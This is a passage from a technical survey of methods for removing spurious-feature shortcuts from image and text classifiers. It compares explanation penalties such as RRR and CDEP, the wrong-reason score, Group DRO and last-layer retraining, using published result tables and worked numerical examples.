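| Ordinary training | 46% | 79% | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 88% | 67% |
| Splitting, distance correlation | 49% | 79% | 76% |
| Splitting, maximum mean discrepancy | 49% | 74% | 82% |
| Splitting, mutual information (MINE) | 85% | 88% | 52% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 85% | 88% | 54% |

The three splitting methods share a category, an architecture and a goal, but only MINE did as well as rebalancing in the reversed test. The other two barely improved on ordinary training. Overcorrection probably doesn't explain the strong results of MINE and rebalancing, because both also led on the balanced test set.

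The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts the patient's sex from the part of the representation reserved for the diagnosis, where 50% is chance. MINE removed nearly all the information about sex from that part and rebalancing did not, though their AUROC scores were almost identical. This difference doesn't follow the categories either, since the other two splitting methods left more of this information than rebalancing did.

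Müller and Berens got the most consistent results across all three of their datasets by combining rebalancing, a data-centric method, with distance correlation, a model-centric one. A developer who considered only one of these categories would not have found that combination.

Weber and colleagues similarly found that the success of explanation-based corrections varies with the model, the dataset and the explanation method. A method's category is useful for describing how it works and for designing controlled comparisons, but it is weak evidence of how well the method will perform.

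### Choosing candidates

Sorting correction methods by what the developer knows about the spurious feature is more useful than sorting them by the level at which they intervene, because that knowledge determines which methods can work. RRR and Group DRO are both model-level methods that change the loss, but RRR needs masks and Group DRO needs group labels. Group DRO also needs some training examples that break the correlation, whereas RRR does not.

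The rows of the table below therefore correspond to three levels of knowledge about the spurious feature. A developer who knows where the feature is in each image can usually record its value too, so methods from the second row are also available. But a developer may be able to record the value without being able to locate the feature, as with gender in the hair-colour task.

Methods in the last row replace this knowledge with assumptions, commonly that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature and that some training examples contradict it. If either assumption is false, these methods may give extra weight to the wrong examples. Detection may be worth trying first, since finding the feature makes it possible to use the methods in the other rows.

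The columns show what each method changes, and the choice among them depends largely on what the user can access. Someone who can only send prompts to a language model is limited to the last column. Retraining the final layer requires access to the network but takes less compute than training all of it. Methods from different columns can often be combined, as with rebalancing and distance correlation. The entries are unranked candidates to test, and a dash means that the surveys contain no clear example.

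| What is known | Data | Loss | Representation | Final layer | Prompt or test-time input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its place in the input | CE; pasting the core object onto other backgrounds | RRR, RRR-G, RBR, CDEP; HINT if the mask covers the core feature | Fine-tuning so that the full image and the core region alone produce similar features | – | Masking or replacing the misleading words |
| A label for each example | Rebalancing | Group DRO; weighting examples by group | Splitting the representation, as in MINE; ClArC | Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains this layer on balanced groups | – |
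| Only a suspicion | Pasting the region that an attribution map highlights onto random backgrounds | Extra weight for examples that a shortcut-prone helper network finds hard; Group DRO with guessed groups | Pruning units that seem unimportant according to explanations | Retraining on examples about which several regularised models disagree | Shuffling the answer options and taking a majority vote; calibration with an empty input |

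## Correcting a model when the spurious feature can be marked in the input

If a person can mark a spurious feature, such as the grey square in a DecoyMNIST image, with a feedback mask of 1s and 0s, a correction method can use that information directly. Most methods that use such masks train the network to minimise a sum of two errors:

total error = prediction error + λ × explanation error

Ordinary training minimises the prediction error. The explanation error is large when an attribution map highlights pixels that the mask excludes, and the weight λ (lambda) determines how much it counts. This penalty pushes the network towards using the digit rather than the square.

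### The six methods

RRR (Right for the Right Reasons) uses input gradients. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the network's output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. (The output here is the sum of the log probabilities of all classes.) RRR multiplies each gradient by the pixel's mask value, squares the result and adds up the squares:

RRR penalty = Σ (mask value × gradient)²

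Pixels with a mask value of 0 add nothing to the penalty, so it does not limit how sensitive the network is to the digit.

In an invented example, an image has only four pixels, two in the digit and two in the square. Network A relies mainly on the square and network B on the digit.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients in the digit | 0.2 and −0.1 | 0.6 and −0.5 |
| Gradients in the square | 0.5 and −0.4 | 0.1 and 0 |
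| Probability of the correct class | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prediction error, −ln(probability) | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| RRR penalty | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 | 0.01 + 0 = 0.01 |
| **Total error, λ = 0** | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| **Total error, λ = 0.1** | 0.146 | 0.224 |
| **Total error, λ = 1** | 0.515 | 0.233 |

Ordinary training (λ = 0) favours network A because A is more confident. Raising λ to 0.1 does not change this, but network B has the lower total error once λ exceeds about 0.3.

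If the validation data contain the same shortcut, choosing λ by validation accuracy would favour too small a value. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two parts of the total error are about equally large. In their tests, a λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference. A much larger λ made the prediction error a negligible part of the total, and the network did no better than guessing.

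They also considered rewarding large gradients on the digit but decided against it, because a network that is already confident often has small gradients on relevant pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) introduced RRR-G, which replaces input gradients with GradCAM. GradCAM takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each one by how strongly it affects a class's score, and adds them up. RRR-G scales the resulting map, multiplies it by the mask and penalises the square of what remains. GradCAM maps are coarser than the image and must be enlarged to fit it, so they locate a small square only roughly.

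RBR (Right for Better Reasons) adds influence functions, which estimate how much changing each pixel of a training image would affect what the network learns from it. RBR multiplies this influence by the input gradient and penalises the square of the product inside the mask. This is slow because it requires second-order derivatives.

CDEP uses an explainer called contextual decomposition, which goes through the network layer by layer and splits each output score into the part due to the marked region and the part due to everything else. The penalty is the absolute value of the marked region's part.

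Like RRR-G, HINT uses GradCAM, but its mask has 1s on the core feature. The explanation error is the mean squared difference between the scaled map and the mask, so it is smallest when the map covers only the digit. Highlighting the square adds to this error, but the square makes up only 16 of the 784 pixels.

CE (CounterExamples) adds training images without changing the objective. Each added image is a copy of an original with the same label but different values in the marked pixels. These values can be random, fixed, or taken from other images of the same class. In the copies, the shade of the square no longer indicates the digit, so a network that relies on it makes errors during training.

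### Accuracy with correct masks

Friedrich and colleagues compared all six methods on DecoyMNIST, DecoyFMNIST and the ISIC19 skin lesion images. They used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for the two decoy tasks, and VGG16, a much larger network already trained on ImageNet, for ISIC19. They trained every network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), with a mask for every image that had a marked feature, and averaged the results over five runs.

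| Test accuracy | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | ISIC19 without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| CE | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

All six methods worked on DecoyMNIST. RRR recovered the whole gap between the biased and clean networks, CDEP recovered 91% of it (18.2 / 19.9) and HINT 89% (17.7 / 19.9). The methods differed much more on DecoyFMNIST, where RRR recovered 101% of the gap (31.1 / 30.8), CDEP 60% (18.4 / 30.8) and HINT none. RRR-G and CDEP also reached only about 90% training accuracy on DecoyFMNIST, compared with 98.7% for the clean network, so their penalties seem to have made it harder to learn the clothes as well as the spurious feature.

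These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. For the decoy tasks, Friedrich and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. A developer with no clean test data could not choose λ this way. Choosing it this way also gives the five methods that use λ an advantage over CE, which does not.

No method raised accuracy on ISIC19, and RBR lowered it by eight points. This is weak evidence that the methods failed, since there may have been no lost accuracy to recover. Results on the second test set, in which every benign lesion has a patch, give some reason to doubt that RRR worked. The ordinary network scored 4.6 points higher on that set than on the one without patches. This difference should have shrunk if RRR had stopped the network from using the patches, but it grew to 6.1 points.

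### The wrong-reason score

Accuracy does not show which part of an image a network used, so Friedrich and colleagues also proposed the wrong-reason score:

wrong-reason score = highlighted pixels inside the mask / all pixels inside the mask

A pixel counts as highlighted if its attribution is above a threshold after negative attributions are set to zero and the rest are scaled to between 0 and 1. The threshold can be the average attribution over all maps in the test set. If 4 of the 16 pixels in a square are above it, the score is 25%. In the paper's notation, WR(X, M) = sum(b(norm⁺(expl(X))) ∘ M) / sum(M), where expl(X) is the attribution map for image X, norm⁺ does the scaling, b applies the threshold, M is the mask and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel.

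They calculated the score with three explainers, whichever one the correction had used. The results for DecoyMNIST were as follows.

| Wrong-reason score | Input gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR-G | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| RBR | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| HINT | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
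| CE | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

RRR and RRR-G each reduced the score most when it was measured with the explainer used in training. RRR, which penalises input gradients, brought the score to zero with input gradients but only to 32.1% with LIME. A developer who checked RRR only with input gradients would get a misleadingly good result, because the training had optimised those gradients.

The remaining 32.1% may mean that the network still uses the square to some extent, or LIME might highlight part of the square even for a network that ignores it. A score for the network trained on clean images would help distinguish these explanations, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report one. RRR's accuracy matched that of the clean network, which suggests that much of the 32.1% comes from LIME.

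Accuracy and the GradCAM score also do not always improve together. HINT raised accuracy on DecoyMNIST by 17.7 points, but its GradCAM score worsened, rising from 38.7% to 46.8%. On DecoyFMNIST, HINT's GradCAM score improved, falling from 34.8% to 27.8%, with no gain in accuracy.

On ISIC19, RRR-G cut the GradCAM score from 35.2% to 0.9% and left accuracy unchanged. Friedrich and colleagues take this as evidence that the correction improved the network's explanations. The GradCAM maps did improve, but this does not show that the network makes its decisions differently.

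### Poor masks, few masks and late correction

Friedrich and colleagues next tested how much mask quality matters. Half masks covered only half of the correct region. Meaningless masks marked a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from the square and the object. Empty masks marked nothing. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with ordinary training.

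| Task and mask | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | CDEP | HINT | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST, correct | +19.9 | +18.5 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +20.0 |
| DecoyMNIST, half | +19.6 | +9.5 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +17.7 | +6.7 |
| DecoyMNIST, meaningless | +3.3 | −4.2 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +4.1 | +0.3 |
| DecoyMNIST, empty | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +3.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| DecoyFMNIST, correct | +31.1 | +20.3 | +29.3 | +18.4 | −0.1 | +29.4 |
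| DecoyFMNIST, half | +24.2 | +12.4 | +16.0 | +16.8 | +21.0 | +3.4 |
| DecoyFMNIST, meaningless | +1.4 | +7.9 | −37.3 | +12.2 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| DecoyFMNIST, empty | +1.3 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +6.0 | −2.3 | −0.4 |

CDEP produced the most troubling result. It gained 17.8 points on DecoyMNIST from masks that contained no information about the square, almost as much as from correct ones, so the information in the masks can't explain its success. With empty masks, which leave no region to penalise, it gained only 3.5 points, less than the variation between runs. The penalty, which had a weight of a million, may restrain the network in some general way wherever it is applied.

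RBR, by contrast, lost 22.1 points on DecoyMNIST when given meaningless masks, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so the loss varied widely between runs. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training collapsed and the network's predictions became random. If a person sometimes marks the wrong place, a network corrected with RBR could therefore perform much worse than an uncorrected one.

RRR did best in this test. Meaningless masks changed its results little, and it kept most of its gain with half masks. With half masks on DecoyMNIST, RRR-G lost almost half of its gain and CE lost about two thirds. Friedrich and colleagues therefore overstate the results for these two methods when they conclude that half masks are nearly as good as correct ones. CE does worse with half masks because the added images still contain half of the original square, whose shade reveals the class.

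Oddly, HINT gained nothing on DecoyFMNIST when the masks covered the whole garment, but 21 points when they covered half of it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the core feature isn't enough on this task, but that doesn't explain why less information helped. The weight λ may be involved, since they set it to 1,000 for HINT on DecoyMNIST but only 0.1 on DecoyFMNIST, which could be too small to change the network much. However, they list the same weight for all their experiments on DecoyFMNIST, including the one with half masks, where HINT did improve. HINT's 58.2% is therefore poor evidence that rewards fail on harder images, and its 20-point deficit to RRR-G may have more to do with settings than with the choice between rewards and penalties.

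To test interaction efficiency, Friedrich and colleagues gave each method masks for only a random subset of the images. A few dozen were enough for RRR, while CE needed considerably more. Ross and colleagues had found that the number needed also depends on how training uses the masks. On tiny artificial images with two equally valid rules, they needed about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data, to move a network from one rule to the other. When every small batch of training examples included some with masks, 50 were enough.

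The last test, called "switch XIL on", starts with a network that already uses the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks normally for 50 epochs, then applied each correction. RRR, RRR-G, HINT and CE restored accuracy, although accuracy under RRR dropped sharply before it recovered, while CDEP and RBR failed. When correction begins on a network that already relies on the square, the explanation error can be far larger than the prediction error, which makes training unstable. A developer could use the four successful methods on an existing network without retraining it from scratch, at least at this small scale.

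Training time may also influence the choice of method. Ordinary training on DecoyMNIST took 96 seconds, compared with 178 for CE, 286 for HINT, 291 for RRR-G, 451 for CDEP, 492 for RRR and 1,009 for RBR.

### Combining several explainers

Each penalty mainly improves the map it optimises, so an obvious remedy is to penalise several maps at once. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tried this in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* by summing the explanation errors of several methods, each with its own λ.

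On DecoyMNIST, combining RRR with RRR-G gave wrong-reason scores of 0.0% with input gradients and 3.1% with GradCAM. Adding RBR lowered the LIME score to 27.9%, from 32.1% with RRR alone. No combination used LIME in training, so this modest improvement came from training with other explainers.

Accuracy did not improve in the same way. On DecoyFMNIST, the three penalties together reached 88.4%, slightly less than RRR alone, and the best pair, RRR with RBR, reached 89.5%, a negligible gain. Some pairs did worse than either penalty alone. On DecoyMNIST, RRR with HINT scored 94.4%, compared with 98.8% for RRR alone and 96.6% for HINT alone.

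Combining penalties and rewards did produce better maps. With RRR-G and HINT together, the input-gradient score on DecoyMNIST was 1.0%, and neither method had come close to that alone. (The paper gives HINT's own score as 21.9%, but the earlier comparison gives 11.9% with the same standard deviation, so one of the two is probably a misprint.) However, the pair's accuracy was 94.6%, again below that of either method alone. Penalising more maps therefore improves a network's scores under more explainers and takes more computation, but in these tests it did little to improve accuracy.

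### Penalising gradients around each image

RRR has a weakness that adding more explainers does not necessarily fix. A gradient measures how the network's output responds to a very small change in one image. Suppose a network's output stays the same when the shade of a square moves from 155 to 156, but changes completely when the shade drops to 30. The gradient at 155 is zero, so RRR applies no penalty even though the network still uses the square.

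*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) trains networks to keep the same prediction when the marked pixels change. Its method, IBP-Ex, uses interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every allowed change. The best results came from combining IBP-Ex with an earlier attribution method.

Ghitu and colleagues apply the same idea to the gradients. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient in the marked region across a chosen range of changes to the marked pixels, not just the gradient at the original image. In the example, a wide enough range would include the shades at which the answer changes.

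Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so R4 has three versions that estimate it. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step, and both can miss the worst case. Cert-R4 uses interval bounds to calculate an upper limit on the true maximum, so it may penalise too much.

Ghitu and colleagues tested them on Decoy MNIST, Decoy DERM, the ISIC skin lesions, part of Salient ImageNet, Decoy IMDB and Plant. In Decoy IMDB, a set of film reviews, every positive training review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contains one of the two words at random. Plant contains images of leaves in which the background is the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy on every dataset except Salient ImageNet.

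| Worst-group accuracy | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| RRR | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| RRR with smoothed gradients | 85.3% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7% | 67.5% | – | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| IBP-Ex and RRR | 88.1% | 70.1% | – | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
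| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Cert-R4 beat the combination of IBP-Ex and RRR by six to eight points on Decoy MNIST, Decoy DERM and Plant. Its average group accuracy was also highest on those three, at 97.0%, 78.2% and 82.7%. On ISIC it led that combination by less than a point, with a standard deviation of 9.2, so there is no clear difference. The Plant scores for Rand-R4 and RRR are even less certain, with standard deviations of 29 and 21 points.

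On Salient ImageNet, Ghitu and colleagues measured the network's sensitivity to changes in core regions relative to changes in spurious ones. Adv-R4 raised this measure from 48.5 to 68.5 and kept accuracy at 99.1%. RRR raised it only to 51.6 and lowered accuracy to 95.5%.

Cert-R4 is also the hardest version to use. Its accuracy fell quickly when the number of layers changed, and interval bounds become too loose to be useful in large networks. Ghitu and colleagues report no Cert-R4 results for Decoy IMDB or Salient ImageNet, where they fine-tuned the larger networks BERT and ResNet-18.

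On Decoy MNIST, reducing the share of images with masks hardly affected Cert-R4 until no masks were left. Errors in the masks mattered more. Enlarged masks did the most harm because they covered part of the core feature, while shrunken masks had little effect. Together with RRR's good results from half masks, this suggests that a person who is unsure where a spurious feature ends should mark too little rather than too much.

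Most of the methods also use weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that makes a network respond more smoothly to all its inputs. When Ghitu and colleagues held weight decay fixed on Decoy MNIST, RRR, alone or combined with IBP-Ex, scored about the same however many images had masks, but its accuracy fell quickly when they changed the weight decay. General smoothing may therefore account for some of the improvement that researchers have credited to masks. Heo and colleagues had already argued that earlier methods depend on strong smoothing, which also makes it harder to learn the core feature.

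Friedrich and colleagues' results show that this can't be the whole explanation for RRR. In their network, correct masks raised accuracy on DecoyMNIST by 19.9 points and meaningless ones by only 3.3. But few comparisons include meaningless masks as a control, and without that control we can't tell how much the masks contributed.

### Whether attribution maps are a reliable target

All methods that penalise an attribution map assume that changing the map changes how the network decides. Critics object that a map can misrepresent how the network decides. Ghitu and colleagues cite work in which two images that look identical and receive the same prediction produce opposite attributions. Different explainers can also produce different maps for the same network. In one of Friedrich and colleagues' examples, the GradCAM map of the biased DecoyMNIST network did not highlight the square, although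 the network's accuracy shows that it used such squares. A person who saw only that map would have had no reason to mark the square.

Ross and colleagues reply that input gradients are faithful by definition, since they measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. They acknowledge that this covers only small changes, but they also have evidence that the penalty changes behaviour. In one experiment, they joined four measurements of a flower to 30 measurements of a tumour, so that either set could predict the class. An ordinary network scored 92%, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with RRR and masks on the flower measurements scored almost the same with and without those measurements.

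The most direct test gave less favourable results. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted clothes from Fashion-MNIST onto small photographs and added one of three spurious features: a coloured square, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. The feature matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with four kinds of guidance, each based on a mask of the garment.

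Two of these methods act on the attribution map. "Invariance" penalises attribution outside the garment, and "Alignment" rewards a map that matches the mask. The other two change the training images. "Sufficiency" also trains the network on copies that show only the garment, and "Uncertainty" trains it to avoid confident predictions when the garment is missing.

Guiding the map raised the share of attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random spurious features by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested networks on the garment alone and on the spurious feature alone. In these tests, sufficiency shifted the networks towards the garment more reliably than the other individual methods, especially when the spurious feature was a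 square or a strongly correlated background.

These results are a good reason not to accept a better map as proof of a correction, but they do not show that RRR fails. Invariance scales each map so that its values add up to one. A network can then reduce the penalty by becoming more sensitive to the garment, without becoming less sensitive to the square. RRR penalises the gradients themselves, so a network cannot reduce its penalty this way. The Invariance penalty may also have been weak. Dembinsky and colleagues used values of λ up to 1, and the Invariance error was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the prediction error, well outside the range that Ross and colleagues recommend. Dembinsky and colleagues consider their range of λ sufficient because small values already changed the maps and larger ones added little.

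A more faithful explainer helps a person find a shortcut, but only a test of the network's answers can show whether a correction has removed it. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering pixels in order of their attribution and checking how soon the prediction changed. For a biased network, a map that highlights the square can score very well because the square drives the decision. Conversely, when the background matched the class in 95% of training images, Sufficiency improved the ResNet-18's accuracy and increased its reliance on the garment, yet faithfulness fell for all six explainers they tried.

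CE and Sufficiency avoid much of the problem because they need a map only to help a person notice the spurious feature, if they need one at all. The mask then determines how the training images change, without an explainer. Both methods still need the feature to occupy its own region of the image. Sufficiency helped less with the tint because cutting out the background leaves the garment tinted. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let a person reject an entire concept instead of marking pixels. Their method then scores how strongly each training image shows that concept and uses the scores as labels to reweight the data.

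## Correcting a model when each example is labelled for the spurious feature

A patient's record usually states their sex, even though nobody can mark it on a chest X-ray with a mask. A developer can use group labels like this to change how much each group counts in training, to retrain only the final layer on balanced data, or to change the features the network computes.

All of these methods need some examples that break the correlation, which the DecoyMNIST training images lack.

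### Changing how much each group counts

Reweighting multiplies the error on each example by a weight that depends on the size of its group:

weight = all examples / (number of groups × examples in this group)

In the earlier dataset with groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, a majority image gets a weight of 1,000 / (4 × 490) = 0.51 and a minority image gets 1,000 / (4 × 10) = 25. The weights in each group add up to 250, so all four groups count equally.

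Resampling has the same aim but changes which examples the network sees. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions for balancing classes, which also work for groups. Subsetting cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which here leaves 40 images and discards 960. Upsampling keeps all the images but picks a group at random, then an image from it, so each minority image appears 49 times as often as each majority image. On average, upsampling is mathematically equivalent to reweighting. Because the network sees the same 20 minority images repeatedly, it may memorise them.

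Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, choose weights that give every class the same mix of values of the spurious feature, rather than weights that make the groups equal in size. For these four groups, both approaches happen to produce the same 0.51 and 25.

Weights based on size ignore how hard each group is to learn. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights during training, with the aim of minimising the average error of whichever group currently has the highest:

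minimise over networks: the maximum over groups of (average error in the group)

At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's error, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × error in the group)

The step size η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose the four groups start with weights of 25% each, the minority groups have an error of 2.0, the majority groups have an error of 0.1, and η is 0.1. After one step, the weights are about 27% for each minority group and 23% for each majority group. If the errors stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would be about 43% and 7%. In practice, the minority groups' errors fall as their weights rise, and the weights stop changing once the errors are equal.

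Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with upsampling after tuning both, along with ordinary training, for worst-group accuracy.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Upsampling | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Upsampling achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks but none on MultiNLI, where it seems to have emphasised the rarest group too much relative to the others. Group DRO made gains but lowered accuracy over all examples, from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI.

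Better fixed weights might not have closed the gap. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as Group DRO when the error is a convex function of the model's parameters, as in logistic regression. For neural networks there may be no such set. In their counterexample with two data points, a compromise solution has an error of at most 0.6 on each point, but minimising the weighted error gives a solution with an error of 1.0 on one of them, whatever the weights.

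### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

A large network can memorise its training set. Its training error is then almost zero in every group, including the worst one, so Group DRO has no high-error group to prioritise. Regularisation prevents this by limiting how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms: stopping training early and a penalty on large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual.

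| Worst-group accuracy on test data | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Ordinary training, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
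| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, Group DRO made no difference on the hair-colour task and hardly any on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues say the same of Waterbirds, although their figures show a gain of 17 points. Regularisation made ordinary training worse on both image tasks. When a network can't fit every example, ordinary training leads to errors mostly in the minority groups, because they contribute least to the average loss. The stronger weight penalty did not help on MultiNLI, so the right form of regularisation depends on the task.

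Models still generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's error, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, a group of 10 gets an extra 0.63 and a group of 490 an extra 0.09, so training gives more weight to the smaller group.

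This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered accuracy over all images from 96.6% to 93.7%. On the hair-colour task, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. When C was too large, accuracy rose on the smallest groups but fell on the largest. Choosing C and the strength of regularisation requires validation data with enough minority examples to measure accuracy on them. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example.

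### Retraining only the final layer

In most classifiers, the earlier layers compute features and the final layer computes a weighted sum of them. Suppose that positive values indicate waterbirds, and that a photograph of a waterbird on land has a bird feature of +1 and a background feature of −1. If the final layer gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 3, the total is 1 − 3 = −2 and the network predicts "landbird". Swapping the two weights gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the network correctly predicts "waterbird" without any change to the features.

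Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced, makes this kind of change in three steps:

1. Train a network normally on the biased data.
2. Assemble a small set with the same number of examples from every group, preferably ones the network has not trained on.
3. Keep the earlier layers fixed and fit a new final layer to this set, using logistic regression.

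DFR needs group labels only for the small set, and fitting one layer takes minutes even for large ImageNet networks. Its main assumption is that ordinary training has already learned good features and only weighted them badly, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also describes.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

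| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All backgrounds grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds did badly when the background didn't match, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained on grey. It had clearly learned the core feature. However, all these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds before training on any biased data.

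Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature. The bottom image was the core feature and, depending on the task, showed one of a harder pair of digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top image predicted the bottom one in every training example, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Fitting a new final layer to balanced data still gave high accuracy on the digits and clothes, but not on the cars and trucks. When 1% or 5% of the training images broke the correlation, a new final layer came close to the best possible accuracy on all three tasks.

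In an earlier experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks gave the same answers whichever photograph accompanied a digit. But a network can represent a feature internally even when its answers don't depend on it. DFR is likely to fail when the core feature is much more complex than the spurious one and the two coincide in every training example.

The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. If the data set aside contain only ten waterbirds on land, DFR can use only 40 images, ten from each group, and Delzer and Bender point out that these may not represent their groups well. Reusing training images would provide more, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that this works less well.

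Retraining the final layer had sometimes helped even when the new data appeared as imbalanced as the training data, and Hill and colleagues later examined why. They found that retraining raised worst-group accuracy sharply when the new data had a better group balance than the training data, but did not beat ordinary training when the balance was the same. A developer who retrains the final layer on more data from the same biased source should therefore expect little benefit. Hill and colleagues had first suspected that ordinary training squeezes the features of all training images in a class towards a single average, dominated by the majority group, and that new images escape this effect. They found no such collapse within the usual length of training on four standard datasets.

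### How much of the shortcut lies outside the final layer

If a shortcut consisted only of badly chosen weights in the final layer, DFR could remove it completely. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested where shortcuts arise in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) by training some layers of a network on biased images and the others on clean versions of the same images. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final layer, and measured the error on clean test images. They used Waterbirds, the hair-colour task, and small photographs of ten kinds of object with a handwritten digit as a watermark. In the main experiments, they replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with a version in which the spurious feature matched the class.

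A ResNet-18 trained entirely on clean Waterbirds images had an error of 2.1%, and one trained entirely on biased images had an error of 18.2%. Training only the final layer on clean images removed 67% of this 16.1-point gap. The remaining 5.3 points or so came from the earlier layers, whose features had lost some information about the birds. Across three tasks and four network designs, the same step removed between 67% and 88% of the gap.

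The reverse experiment suggests that the earlier layers matter even more. When they were trained on clean images, training the final layer on biased ones did almost no harm in the Waterbirds and watermark tasks, but accounted for up to 17.5% of the damage in the hair-colour task. A final layer can rely heavily on the background only if the earlier layers provide a usable background feature.

This means that DFR's central assumption is largely correct but that its results are limited. Even with plenty of clean data for retraining the final layer, 12% to 33% of the damage remained, and DFR normally has much less data. These figures are for average error on clean images, so the share left in worst-group accuracy could differ. By the same measurements, retraining the last two blocks would have left only 1% to 8%. But the second-to-last block has far more weights than the final layer, so fitting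 it to a few dozen balanced images would risk memorising them.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that corrections aimed at particular layers should suit the dataset and network. In a small vision transformer, two early blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the watermark, while in the hair-colour task most of the encoding of gender took place just before the final layer. When they changed the learning rate of individual blocks, their measurements partly predicted which changes would help, but the measurements could not predict the effect of changing the weight penalty.

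### Removing a direction from the features

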